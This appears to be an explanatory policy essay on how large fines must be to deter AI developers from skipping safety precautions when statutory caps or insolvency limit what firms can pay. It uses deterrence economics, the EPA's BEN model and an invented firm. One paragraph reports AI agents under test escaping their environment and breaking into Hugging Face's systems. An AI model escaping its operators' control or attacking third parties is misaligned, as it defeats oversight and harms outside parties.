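# Setting penalties for AI harms when fines are capped and losses exceed what firms can pay

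## What happens when an AI fine has a ceiling and the harm does not?

Governments fine firms to discourage them from building or running artificial intelligence (AI) systems unsafely, and courts order firms to pay damages for harm already done. A firm pays a fine to the state for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed, and pays damages to the people it harmed, usually after they sue. Both have an upper limit in practice, because many statutes cap fines, often at a share of the firm's revenue, and no firm can pay more than it has. The harm that an AI system might do has no such limit. A firm that compares what it gains by skipping a safety precaution with the most it could lose may therefore decide to skip it, even when the public stands to lose far more than the firm gains.

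*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) treats negative externalities, or costs that fall on outsiders, as the central policy problem of advanced AI, because developers create risks, including catastrophic ones, that other people bear. The textbook response is to make developers bear (or "internalise") the cost of the harm, so that they take it into account when deciding what to build and when to release it. Money penalties are one way to do that.

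### Compensation, deterrence and who collects

A penalty can compensate victims for some of what they lost, and it can deter firms by changing what they do before anyone is harmed. One payment often does both, but it can also do only one. A fine may deter firms but leave victims with nothing because the money goes to the state, while a public relief fund pays victims without deterring anyone. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) separates the two failures that follow when a firm owes more than it can pay: the firm takes too little care, and the victims absorb the shortfall. Deterrence, unlike compensation, works before any payment is made. As Weil points out, the expectation of having to pay shapes a company's decisions, so nobody would ever have to collect a penalty that deterred perfectly.

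Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of public enforcement, argue that the case for having regulators fine firms, rather than leaving victims to sue, depends on who knows the source of the harm. Private suits make use of victims' knowledge of who harmed them, but where victims lack that knowledge, or the culprit is hard to find, the state has to investigate, as it does for most crimes and many breaches of safety rules. AI harms probably include both kinds of case. A customer who loses money by following a company's chatbot knows whom to sue, while someone cheated by a fraudster using a cloned voice may never learn which company's model produced it.

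Fines can also be imposed before any harm occurs, whereas damages have to wait until after it. Polinsky and Shavell use the example of a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank. The authorities can penalise the firm for using the tank, or they can wait and penalise it for a spill. A fine for skipping a safety test is like the penalty for using the tank.

When a damages claim reaches court, the outcome depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than it reasonably should have. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was. Strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they have to measure the harm but don't have to work out what proper conduct would have been. It also gives firms a reason to limit how much of a risky activity they do. A careful driver who is liable only for negligence can ignore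 the risk that each extra mile adds, but under strict liability the driver would have to pay for any resulting harm.

Weil favours strict liability for AI, partly because negligence would push developers only towards well-established safety practices, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. He is responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who worry that strict liability would hinder innovation. They disagree about when a firm should owe damages, but under either rule the damages can exceed what the firm can pay.

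### The two ceilings

The first ceiling is legal. Legislators often set it as a percentage of turnover, a firm's total revenue over a year before costs. Turnover is a poor guide to profit or wealth, especially in the AI industry. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had revenue of $3.7 billion and an estimated loss of $5 billion in 2024, and a valuation of $300 billion in March 2025. A fine set at a small percentage of that revenue would have been a much smaller percentage of the valuation. The main European example is the EU's AI Act, which caps fines for providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many tasks and go into many products) at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page.

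The second ceiling is the firm's ability to pay, meaning the most that anyone can collect from it, including insurance, before it is insolvent. An insolvent firm cannot pay its debts, and a bankruptcy court typically divides what is left among its creditors. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they put into the company, but creditors normally cannot pursue the shareholders' other wealth. Raising a penalty above this ceiling makes no difference to the firm, which lawyers then call judgment-proof.

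In 2018, the UK's privacy regulator fined Facebook £500,000, the legal maximum, over the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a researcher harvested the details of up to 87 million people and passed some of them to a political consultancy's parent company. *A Facebook Fine for the Cambridge Analytica Scandal May Not Be Big* (Meyer, 2018) explains that an older law applied because the conduct predated the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which allows fines of up to 4% of global revenue. The head of the regulator said that the fine would "inevitably have been significantly higher" under the new rules. Facebook could easily have paid more than the cap allowed. The fine it did pay went to the UK Treasury.

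Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, ran into the second limit, which is what a firm can pay. In April 2026 a US federal court ordered it to pay a criminal fine of $3.544 billion and forfeit another $2 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*. The law permitted penalties on that scale, but the company was already bankrupt. Insurance Journal's *Purdue Pharma Receives $5.5B Sentence, Paving Way for Opioid Settlement* (2026) reports that the department will collect $225 million, about 4% of the total, on condition that Purdue's remaining assets go to its creditors. Most of these are state and local governments that dealt with the consequences of the opioid crisis.

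The 4% reflects the department's agreement to take less so that Purdue's assets could help fund a $7.4 billion settlement, not how little the company had left. Fines and damages come out of the same assets, so when a company cannot cover both, each dollar the state collects in fines reduces what victims receive by a dollar. The judge accepted the deal as the best outcome open to her, and said she hoped future cases would not teach companies to "pay fines as the cost of doing business."

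Facebook could have paid a larger fine than the law allowed, while Purdue could not pay the penalty the law permitted, and these problems need different remedies. Parliament could have solved the regulator's problem with Facebook by raising the statutory maximum, as the new regulation in effect did. A higher maximum would not have given Purdue more money to pay with. Conversely, requiring a rich firm to carry more insurance does not raise a fine that the law caps at a fraction of what the firm can already pay.

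Trout's earlier *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes strict but capped liability for AI developers. It responds to the worry that a cap would encourage carelessness by noting that a firm's solvency limits its liability anyway. That seems right if the cap is at or above what the firm could pay. A lower cap weakens deterrence because it protects assets the firm would otherwise stand to lose.

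### Which AI harms, and how likely

For most AI harms so far, neither the cap on fines nor the limit on what firms can pay has mattered much. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists harms that are already occurring, including misleading outputs, deepfakes, privacy violations, fraud, product defects and discriminatory decisions. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), which summarises a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial, cites the MIT AI Risk Initiative's count of 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, though better reporting may explain some of the rise. The sums are still modest for large companies. Allianz is tracking individual claims in the millions of euros and thinks such cases could cost the whole insurance industry around $100 million. It also warns that confirmed claims understate the exposure, because it is often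 hard to tell that AI was involved. Allianz has an interest in saying this because it sells insurance, but the point is plausible.

The ceilings start to matter with much larger events. California's law on advanced AI, *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Many large firms could pay $1 billion, but the cases that worry researchers most would cause far greater losses: a terrorist group that designs a pathogen with a model's help, an attack that takes down power grids or financial networks, or a system that escapes its operators' control.

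For scale, Friedman cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina did $125 billion of damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, has estimated that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage and cause wider economic losses in the trillions, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Some people in the industry dismiss such warnings as marketing.

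No AI system has yet caused harm on this scale. The nearest thing to a warning is an incident in July 2026. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face said it had contained the breach. The incident is decent evidence that AI agents can attack a third party without being told to, but we can infer little from it about how often such attacks would end in catastrophe.

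Experts disagree widely on that question. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, distinguishes risks that have already produced documented harm from others that "remain more uncertain but could be severe". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the report as finding that some experts consider loss of control implausible and others think it likely enough to take seriously. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing an extinction-level event, and a tenth gave 25% or more.

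These figures are of limited use for setting penalties. They are judgments with no track record, and they concern AI as a whole, whereas a regulator has to estimate how much risk one firm's decision added. No penalty could be imposed after extinction, so the relevant catastrophes are those in which the legal system still functions but the firm's liabilities exceed its assets.

### An invented firm

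We can compare remedies using one example, in which the firm and all its figures are invented. The firm develops a general-purpose AI model and is deciding whether to skip one safety step before release, such as a round of testing that would delay the launch.

| The example firm | Figure |
|---|---|
| Turnover last year | €10 billion |
| Ability to pay, including insurance | €50 billion |
| Gain from skipping the step | €400 million |
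| Chance of punishment for skipping it | 40% |
| Added chance of a catastrophe | 0.1% |
| Harm if the catastrophe happens | €2 trillion |

The gain is what the firm earns or saves by skipping the step. The chance of punishment is the probability that a regulator detects the violation, proves it and penalises it. The firm can be punished for skipping the step whether or not a catastrophe follows. The €2 trillion harm is between the estimates for Katrina and the pandemic, and is forty times what the firm could pay.

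Skipping the step leaves society worse off on average. A 0.1% chance of losing €2 trillion is an expected harm of €2 billion, five times the firm's gain of €400 million, so the expected net loss is €1.6 billion. If firms made a thousand such decisions with the same odds, they would gain €400 billion in total and cause, on average, one catastrophe costing €2 trillion. The net loss may be larger, because this comparison counts the whole €400 million as a benefit to society, when some of it may be business taken from more careful rivals.

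This verdict depends almost entirely on the 0.1%, which nobody knows how to measure. With the other numbers held fixed, skipping the test is harmful on balance if it adds more than a 0.02% chance of the catastrophe, or one in 5,000. If the added risk is estimated at one in 10,000, the expected harm is €200 million, and on that estimate the firm should skip the test. The 40% plays no part in this calculation because it doesn't change what society stands to lose, though it strongly affects what the firm does.

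## How large must a penalty be to deter?

The example firm gains €400 million by skipping the safety step, but a €400 million fine would not deter it, because it has a 60% chance of never paying. The standard theory of how large a fine must be starts with the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which analyses breaking the law as economists analyse other choices. In Becker's account, people commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time and money. They differ from everyone else in their costs and benefits, not necessarily in their motives.

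### The smallest fine that deters

In Becker's model an offence has two possible outcomes. Offenders whom the authorities convict keep the income from the offence but pay the fine, and the rest keep the income and pay nothing. Call the gain G, the fine F and the chance of punishment p. A violation then brings in G − F with probability p, and G with probability 1 − p, which gives an average of:

p(G − F) + (1 − p)G = G − pF

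A firm that cares only about expected profit complies when the expected fine, pF, is at least as large as its gain from breaking the rule, G. The smallest fine that deters is therefore the gain divided by the chance of punishment, G ÷ p.

For the example firm, that is €400 million ÷ 0.4, or €1 billion. If the firm skips the step, it has a 60% chance of ending up €400 million ahead and a 40% chance of ending up €600 million behind, so its expected gain is zero. Strictly, the fine should be slightly above €1 billion, because at exactly €1 billion the firm has no reason to prefer either choice.

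The €1 billion is the total the firm must stand to lose if the regulator catches it. Confiscating the €400 million gain would count towards that total but would not be enough alone, because it would cost the firm €160 million on average and leave an expected profit of €240 million. Deterrence depends on the firm's own estimate of the chance of punishment, so improvements in detection add to deterrence only once firms notice them.

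### Setting the fine by the harm

Becker thought that the authorities should tolerate some offences, because prevention costs money and some offences do more good than harm. He measured the total loss to society as the sum of the net damage from offences (the harm to others minus the offenders' gain), the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. For fines, the cost of punishment is close to zero because the public receives what the offender pays. Prison harms the offender and also costs the public money.

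If catching offenders cost nothing, the best policy would be to stop offences whose harm exceeds the offender's gain and allow the rest. A penalty equal to the harm does this without anyone having to measure the gain, because an offender who must pay for all the harm goes ahead only if the gain is larger. When some offenders escape, the fine F must exceed the harm H so that the expected fine still equals the harm. If p is the probability that an offender is caught and fined, then pF = H, and the fine is H ÷ p. Becker saw this as the intellectual justification for punitive damages, such as the triple damages that American courts award in antitrust cases.

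In the example, this gives €2 billion ÷ 0.4, or €5 billion. The calculation uses the expected harm because the fine is for skipping the step. A penalty imposed only after the catastrophe would have to reflect the full €2 trillion.

William Landes (1983), in *Optimal Sanctions for Antitrust Violations*, concluded that a fine should equal the total harm to everyone except the offender. In his example, a cartel overcharges its customers by $100. Because they buy less at the higher price, they also lose $50 in benefits. Only the $50 is a loss to society, since the $100 moves from the customers to the cartel, but a $50 fine would not deter firms that expect to make $100. Landes therefore set the fine at $150. A cartel would then form only if it also cut production costs by more than $50, in which case society would be better off with it.

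An AI regulator could easily set fines too low by basing them on society's net loss (the harm minus the firm's gain). Suppose a rival firm stood to gain €1.2 billion from skipping the same step, at a cost of €2 billion to other people. The net loss would be €800 million. If the chance of being fined were 40%, the fine would be €2 billion. The rival would expect to pay €800 million on average, leaving a profit of €400 million, so it would skip the step. Landes does subtract benefits to third parties from the harm. If an earlier launch were worth €200 million to users beyond what they paid, the harm figure would fall to €1.8 billion, and the fine based on that harm would fall from €5 billion to €4.5 billion.

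Enforcement costs raise the required fine slightly. With costs of $10 a case and a one-in-three chance of conviction, Landes adds the $10 to the $150 harm and triples the total, which raises the fine to $480. In a separate article on enforcement costs, Polinsky and Shavell triple only the harm and then add the cost of imposing the fine, which would give $460. The results differ because Landes counts the $10 for every violation, while Polinsky and Shavell count it only for violations that end in a fine. Neither adjustment is likely to matter much for fines in the billions.

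### Which rule suits AI?

Either fine would deter the example firm from skipping the step. The €1 billion fine is enough, so the extra €4 billion would not change the firm's behavior. The two rules give different results when the firm's gain exceeds the expected harm. If skipping the step added a risk of only one in 10,000, the harm-based fine would fall to €500 million. The firm would expect to pay €200 million and would skip the step, as it should, because its gain would exceed the expected harm. The gain-based fine would stay at €1 billion and deter the firm from skipping the step.

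Gain-based fines therefore suit conduct that legislators have decided no firm's gain could justify, because the fine then only has to make the conduct unprofitable. Ginsburg and Wright (2010), in *Antitrust Sanctions*, argue that the total sanction for price-fixing should be just large enough to remove the profit. Falsifying safety results and releasing a model that the firm knows would help terrorists make a pathogen both seem to belong in this category. Even for such conduct, it may not be worth catching every offender. Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, studied acts that are always undesirable, such as tax evasion, and found that complete deterrence can cost more than it saves.

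Harm-based fines suit conduct that is sometimes worthwhile. Skipping a test might be reasonable for a minor update to a model that has already passed it, but reckless for a much more capable model. The firm usually knows better than the regulator what the test would cost, and a harm-based fine lets it use that knowledge when deciding whether to test. Becker made a similar point about antitrust, where economists disagreed over whether some restraints on competition were beneficial. If fines equaled the harm, nobody would have to settle that disagreement in advance, because firms would abandon the harmful restraints, keep the beneficial ones and pay society for the damage.

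One objection is that this lets firms buy permission to break the law. Becker replied that every punishment is a price, and that six months in jail might be the price of stealing a car. His reply works for conduct that is sometimes worthwhile, where the regulator wants firms to weigh the penalty against the benefits. It is much less persuasive for fraud such as Purdue's.

The choice between fines based on harm and fines based on gain also depends on when the regulator imposes a fine. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, compared the two under negligence and under strict liability. In their model, a firm is negligent if the harm exceeds its gain. If the authority measures both correctly, the two fines have the same effect under negligence, because firms whose gain exceeds the harm pay nothing. Under strict liability, a gain-based fine deters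 even firms whose gain is far above the harm. So a gain-based fine can work for conduct that is sometimes worthwhile, as long as the regulator first exempts the cases where the gain exceeds the harm.

### When the estimates are wrong

Polinsky and Shavell argue mainly that court errors undermine penalties based on the offender's gain more easily than penalties based on the harm. Suppose someone would gain $1,000 from a harmful act and the court estimates the gain at $950. A penalty equal to the estimated gain would leave the offender $50 better off, so they would commit the act whether the harm was $2,000 or $200,000. A penalty equal to the estimated harm would fail to deter them only if the court put the harm below $1,000.

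The same thing happens to the example firm if the regulator underestimates its gain by just 5%. An estimate of €380 million leads to a fine of €950 million and an expected payment of €380 million. The firm then skips the step and expects a profit of €20 million, while everyone else bears an expected harm of €2 billion. With a harm-based fine, the regulator could underestimate the harm by 80%, putting it at €400 million instead of €2 billion, and the fine would still be €1 billion.

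Polinsky and Shavell compared gain-based and harm-based penalties by calculating the results for a million people whose gains and harms each ranged evenly from $1 to $100, under a negligence rule and with errors that the people could foresee. With perfect information, the net benefit to society was $16.665 million. When the authority's estimates of gain and harm could each be wrong by up to $1, gain-based penalties reduced that benefit by 32%, while harm-based penalties reduced it by less than 1%. When errors in measuring harm could reach $25 and errors in measuring gain stayed at up to $1, harm-based penalties still reduced it by only 4%, compared with 35% for gain-based penalties.

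When a penalty equals the offender's gain, any underestimate of that gain makes the offence profitable, even if it does enormous harm. If the penalty is based on harm instead, an underestimate changes the offender's decision only if it brings the penalty below the gain. A small underestimate can do that only where harm and gain were already close, so little net harm is at stake.

This result assumes fairly good estimates of harm, which regulators may not have for AI. Polinsky and Shavell prove only that harm-based penalties do better when the errors in measuring harm are small enough. The largest error they consider is $25 on a scale of $100, while an estimate of the chance that a skipped test leads to catastrophe could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the regulator put the added risk at 0.01% when it was really 0.1%, the harm-based fine would be €500 million and the firm would skip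 the step. If it put the risk at 1% instead, the fine would be €50 billion, which is everything the firm can pay.

At the end of their article, Polinsky and Shavell mention a compromise, which is to set the penalty at the gain plus a margin for error. They were thinking of legal costs, which a penalty below the harm might reduce. In American injury cases other than car accidents, the two sides spent nearly a dollar on legal fees and related expenses for every dollar of liability. For AI, the bigger advantage is that the regulator would only need to be confident that the harm exceeded the gain, not estimate the harm precisely. In the example, that means being confident that skipping the step adds more than a 0.02% chance of catastrophe.

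The table below shows how much error the example firm's fine could tolerate under each approach. In the third column, the regulator estimates the chance of punishment correctly. In the fourth, it estimates the gain and harm correctly but wrongly believes the chance of punishment is 40%.

| Fine based on | Size of fine | Largest underestimate before the firm skips the step | Lowest true chance of punishment that still deters |
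|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | €1 billion | None | 40% |
| Gain plus 50% | €1.5 billion | A third of the gain | 27% |
| Twice the gain | €2 billion | Half of the gain | 20% |
| Expected harm | €5 billion | Four-fifths of the harm | 8% |

The harm-based fine has the largest margin for error only because the harm is five times the gain, and that margin would shrink if the two were closer. A regulator could plausibly estimate the money saved by skipping a test to within a factor of two, but would struggle to estimate catastrophic risk to within a factor of five, which is what an underestimate of four-fifths amounts to. For a specific required precaution, a fine of about twice the gain therefore seems the better starting point, though this depends on how well regulators can estimate the gain. The harm-based figure is still useful as a rough upper limit where skipping the precaution is sometimes justified.

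Much also depends on whether firms can predict regulators' mistakes in estimating the gain. A firm that cannot predict them responds to the average fine, so under strict liability random overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Regulators' errors are unlikely to be random, because regulators will have to get many of their figures from the firm, which has a reason to understate its gain and will know when it has done so.

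### Large fines and rare detection

The formula treats the fine and the chance of punishment as interchangeable. A 4% chance of a €10 billion fine costs the firm the same on average as a 40% chance of a €1 billion fine. Raising the chance of punishment means paying for more investigators, while raising the fine in a statute costs almost nothing. Becker pointed out that if offenders care only about averages, the cheapest policy is to push the chance of punishment towards zero and raise the fine to compensate.

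A larger fine cannot make up for a low chance of punishment if the firm cannot pay it. The example firm can pay at most €50 billion, so if the chance of punishment is below 0.8%, the expected fine will always be less than its €400 million gain. For the expected fine to match the full expected harm of €2 billion, the chance must be at least 4%. A legal cap below €50 billion would raise both thresholds. Becker noted that fines are not enough where the harm exceeds what offenders can pay, and Kaplow adds that in practice there is always some limit on the maximum fine.

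Becker also argued that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems excessive, so raising the fine lowers the chance of imposing it. If courts' caution about a €10 billion fine cut that chance from 4% to 3%, the expected fine would drop from €400 million to €300 million. Rare and enormous fines also treat similar firms very differently. At a 4% chance, one firm in 25 would pay €10 billion and the other 24 would pay nothing for the same violation. Becker allowed that society might reasonably count this inequality as a loss.

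Becker also qualified the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's rule that punishment should be more severe the less certain it is. The rule holds if the authorities can't change the chance of punishment. If they control both the fine and the chance of punishment, Becker found, more harmful offences often call for raising both. For AI, this suggests that regulators should inspect the most important precautions most closely and set the largest fines for neglecting them.

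So far we have assumed that the firm cares only about average outcomes. A risk-averse firm also dislikes uncertainty, and would comply even if the fine were somewhat below €1 billion. Becker showed that raising the fine by a given percentage deters risk-averse offenders more than raising the chance of punishment by the same percentage, and that the reverse is true for offenders who enjoy risk. Judges have often said that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and two early studies of serious crimes in the United States, which Becker cites, found the same. If so, those criminals on balance enjoyed risk, but this is weak evidence about AI companies. A company whose shareholders own many other stocks may be close to neutral about risk, while founders with most of their wealth in one firm have good reason to be cautious.

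Kaplow argues that risk aversion can weaken the case for huge, rare fines, even though they would frighten cautious firms more, because the risk itself harms those who bear it. When deterring everyone is too expensive, some people will offend anyway and bear that risk. In one of his numerical examples, the largest possible fine was about 11.9 but the best fine was 9.84, because the lower fine reduced the risk enough to justify spending more on detection. He adds that this can't justify fines so small that a slightly larger one would add only trivial risk, so it doesn't support small fines for very rich companies.

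### When every violation draws the maximum

A regulator that imposes the maximum fine for every violation gives firms no reason to choose a lesser violation over a worse one. Economists use the term marginal deterrence for the extra discouragement attached to the worse offence. Landes, citing the economist George Stigler, warns that offenders will tend towards the most harmful offences if the fines for all of them are large and similar.

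Imagine a second firm, under heavy commercial pressure, that would gain €900 million by skipping one test and €1 billion by skipping its whole safety programme. The maximum fine is €2 billion and the chance of punishment is 40%. If both violations draw the maximum, each costs the firm €800 million on average. Skipping one test leaves it €100 million ahead and skipping everything leaves it €200 million ahead, so it skips everything. If the regulator cuts the fine for skipping one test to €1 billion, skipping one test leaves the firm €500 million ahead, so it skips only that test.

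The lower fine is still just enough to deter the original example firm, whose gain is €400 million, but it no longer deters firms that would gain between €400 million and €800 million from skipping the test. The regulator can avoid this trade-off by getting better at detecting the worse violation. If both fines stay at €2 billion but the regulator has a 60% chance of catching a firm that skips its whole programme, the expected fine for skipping everything is €1.2 billion. That is more than the firm would gain, so it again skips only one test.

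A firm that skipped a test may later discover a dangerous flaw in the model it released. If it already faces the maximum fine for skipping the test, the threat of a further fine can't deter it from hiding the flaw and continuing to sell the model. The fine for skipping the test should therefore be below the maximum, so that the firm faces a further penalty if it hides the flaw.

### Fining firms that did nothing wrong

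In a later lecture, Becker said that the state should also consider how likely it is to punish innocent people. Wrongful fines weaken deterrence because a firm gains less by complying if it might be fined anyway. Suppose the regulator fines compliant firms with probability q. A violator then pays pF in fines on average and a compliant firm pays qF, so the fine deters only if (p − q)F ≥ G. With a 10% chance of a wrongful fine, the smallest fine that deters the example firm rises from €1 billion to about €1.33 billion (€400 million ÷ 0.3).

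Raising the fine restores the firm's reason to comply, but it also makes wrongful fines more expensive. At €1.33 billion, a fully compliant firm expects to lose about €133 million to wrongful fines. At the harm-based figure of €5 billion, it expects to lose €500 million, so it would cancel a safe and useful product that would have earned €300 million. Landes warns that in antitrust, too, large fines combined with legal errors can put firms off valuable business. More accurate decisions reduce this problem.

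Vague rules have a similar effect. Suppose the law requires "adequate" testing, and an extra month of tests would lower the firm's chance of a fine by two percentage points. That month is worth €20 million to the firm when the fine is €1 billion, and €100 million when the fine is €5 billion, even if the extra testing makes nobody safer. AI rules are especially likely to be vague, since experts don't yet agree on which precautions work. A regulator can reduce this waste by publishing what it will accept as compliance.

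Some excess caution may be worth tolerating. In the example, preventing one harmful violation saves society €1.6 billion, as much as it would lose if fear of fines stopped four beneficial projects worth €400 million each. A regulator that accepts those figures should lean towards stricter penalties unless they would deter more than four such projects for each violation they prevent. This conclusion also depends on the 0.1% figure.

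### Managers who don't pay the fine

These formulas treat the firm as one decision-maker, but employees decide whether to skip a test, and the company pays the fine. Suppose an executive will receive a €5 million bonus for launching on time and owns 0.1% of the firm. The executive's share of the firm's €400 million gain is worth €400,000. If the firm's value falls by the amount of the fine, a 40% chance of a €1 billion fine also costs the executive €400,000 on average. The two amounts cancel out, so the executive still expects to gain the €5 million bonus. At the same 40% chance, the fine would have to reach €13.5 billion to offset both the bonus and the executive's share of the firm's gain.

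Ginsburg and Wright think ever-larger corporate fines are the wrong answer to this sort of problem in price-fixing cases, and they want sanctions to also take account of the individuals responsible. Shareholders could also make executives forfeit the bonus when the company breaks safety rules. But shareholders have a financial reason to do so only if the expected fine exceeds what the company gains from the violation, so the corporate fine still has to be large enough even when the manager's pay is the immediate problem.

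## How can a regulator estimate the gain and the chance of punishment?

The smallest fine that deters is the gain divided by the chance of punishment, but a regulator doesn't know either number. Part of the gain shows up in the firm's accounts. The rest depends on how the firm would have done if it had complied, which nobody can observe. The chance of punishment depends on how many violations the regulator missed, and the regulator has no record of those.

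### What the firm gains

A firm that skips a safety step saves what the step would have cost in tests, security work, staff time and computing power. A regulator can estimate this saving from the firm's records of earlier tests or from quotes from outside testers. If the firm does the work late, it gains only the use of the money in the meantime.

Skipping the step may also let the firm launch earlier, so that profits start sooner. The regulator can estimate this gain reasonably well from launch plans and sales records. With an earlier launch, some customers who would otherwise have chosen a rival may sign up and stay for years. To measure that gain, the regulator has to compare the firm's sales with an estimate of what they would have been after a later launch. Investors may also pay more for a firm that seems to be ahead. The regulator could estimate this effect from the change in the firm's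 value when it announced the release, after allowing for movements in the whole market.

Suppose the example firm's safety step combined a round of tests with a security upgrade, which the firm carries out a year late. Its €400 million gain might break down like this:

| Part of the gain | Main evidence | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided cost of the tests | Invoices, staff time, computing records | €40 million |
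| Delayed cost of the upgrade | Dates of spending, return on other investments | €10 million |
| Earlier profits | Launch plans, sales records | €100 million |
| Customers won from rivals | Estimated sales after a later launch | €250 million |
| Higher company value | Share price or funding rounds | Mostly counted above |

The last row adds little because investors pay more for a firm when they expect it to earn more, and the other rows already include those earnings. The owners make a separate gain only if investors overestimate the firm's lead and buy shares at the inflated price.

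In a race between developers, market share and company value are likely to matter most, because the value of being first, unlike the cost of a test, grows with the size of the market. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a race in which the first developer to bring a new AI capability to market wins a large prize. In the paper's main settings, the prize, spread over the time that safe development takes, is 100 times the cost of the safety measures. That ratio is an assumption, but even a much smaller prize could far exceed the cost of a test.

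These gains are also the hardest to prove. If the example firm is worth about €50 billion, €250 million is 0.5% of its value, and share prices often move by that much in a day for unrelated reasons. Unlisted developers don't have a daily share price. Gains in market share are no easier to prove. A launch may succeed because the model is better, cheaper or better advertised, so the regulator would have to show how much of the success came from skipping the test.

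If the regulator can prove only the first two rows, it will estimate the gain at €50 million and set the fine at €125 million. The firm then expects to pay €50 million and still be €350 million ahead. Including the earlier profits raises the fine to €375 million, which leaves the firm €250 million ahead. Doubling that fine as a margin for error gives €750 million, which is still less than the €1 billion needed.

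### How the EPA calculates saved costs

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has based fines for air and water pollution on the violator's gain since 1978. Since 1984 its staff have used a computer model called BEN, short for "benefit", and EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models* page still offers a 2024 version. The agency explained the method in a notice in the Federal Register (2005), the US government's official journal. The calculation has five steps:

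1. Staff enter the cost of what the firm should have bought, including equipment, one-off expenses and yearly running costs, with the dates on which it should have complied and actually did.
2. BEN adjusts the costs for inflation and sets out two series of payments, one for complying on time and one for what the firm actually did.
3. It allows for tax, since spending on compliance would have reduced the firm's tax bill.
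4. It converts both series to their value on the day the violation began, using a yearly discount rate, because a payment is less of a burden the later it falls. The difference between the two totals is the firm's benefit on that day.
5. It adds the return on that benefit up to the day the firm pays the penalty.

An AI company might buy a €100 million security system two years late and so avoid running costs of €10 million at the end of each of those years. With a discount rate of 10% and no inflation or tax, complying on time would have cost €100 million + €10 million ÷ 1.1 + €10 million ÷ 1.1², or €117.4 million. Complying late costs €100 million ÷ 1.1², or €82.6 million. The company gains the difference of €34.7 million, which grows to €42 million over the two years. Half of the €42 million is the return on the €100 million, and the other half comes from the running costs that the company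 never paid.

If the company could deduct every cost immediately at a tax rate of 25%, its benefit would fall to €31.5 million. At a discount rate of 20%, which might suit a risky young company better, the benefit before tax would rise to €66 million.

The EPA then adds an amount for the seriousness of the violation and adjusts the total for factors such as willfulness, cooperation and ability to pay. It uses BEN mainly to negotiate settlements. At trial it relies on an expert in financial economics, partly because the defence cannot cross-examine a computer model.

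BEN leaves out any extra revenue from a violation. It needs so little information because it assumes that the firm would have sold just as much if it had complied. When that assumption fails, as when a firm sells the banned pesticide DDT on the black market, the EPA calculates the gain case by case. The agency asked for public comments on whether a general model could handle such cases, and the broad consensus was that none could. The EPA suspects that most wetlands violations are of this kind, because the violator could not have gone ahead without breaking the law. The same would be true of a company that released an AI model that would have failed its safety test.

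In the EPA Science Advisory Board's *An Advisory of the Illegal Competitive Advantage (ICA) Economic Benefit (EB) Advisory* (2005), a panel of mostly academic economists reviewed how the EPA handles these cases and pointed out that counting avoided costs can also overstate the gain. Suppose a company serves 10 million users because it skips a safety check costing €2 per user, and would have served 8 million at the same price if it had run the check. Its avoided cost is €20 million. But it must make less than €2 in profit on each of the extra 2 million users, or it would have served them even with the check, so its true gain is between €16 million and €20 million. This problem does not arise for a one-off test before release, because the cost of the test doesn't depend on the number of users. BEN's method should measure the saved cost of such tests well, but it would be a serious error to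 count only that cost as the gain.

### Head starts and failed launches

The EPA Science Advisory Board panel was sceptical about estimating gains in market share. A regulator can't easily tell what a firm's share would have been without the violation or rule out other reasons for a rise, and a larger share benefits the firm only if it increases profit. The panel also thought that compliance costs were usually too small a part of a firm's costs for a violator to undercut its rivals for long by avoiding them. That point matters less for AI, where the advantage of skipping a test comes mainly from saving time.

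A closer comparison is a firm that starts operating before it has a permit. The panel's example is a company that opens six months early in a market where it takes a year to reach full sales. The early start raises its sales until a year after the permitted opening, when it would have reached full sales anyway. Suppose sales grow steadily over the first year and full sales earn a profit of €20 million a month. The head start is then worth €120 million, but only €30 million of that arrives before the permitted date. A regulator that confiscated only the profits from the illegal six months would miss three-quarters of the gain.

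The panel thought claims of a permanent effect on market share would probably be too speculative to stand up in court. Permanent effects may still occur in AI if business customers build their products around one model and find it expensive to switch. In practice, a regulator should probably count the gain from the head start for as long as the evidence allows, and let the margin for error cover any gain after that.

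The regulator also has to choose whether to base the fine on the gain the firm expected or the gain it made. The panel could not agree on a general rule. Deterrence depends on the expected gain, because the firm decides before it knows how the launch will go. Suppose skipping the step gives the example firm an even chance of gaining €800 million or nothing. A fine based on the expected gain is €1 billion whatever happens. A fine based on the actual gain is €2 billion after a success and zero after a failure, which costs the firm the same on average. But if the law caps fines at €1 billion, a fine based on the actual gain costs the firm only €200 million on average and no longer deters it.

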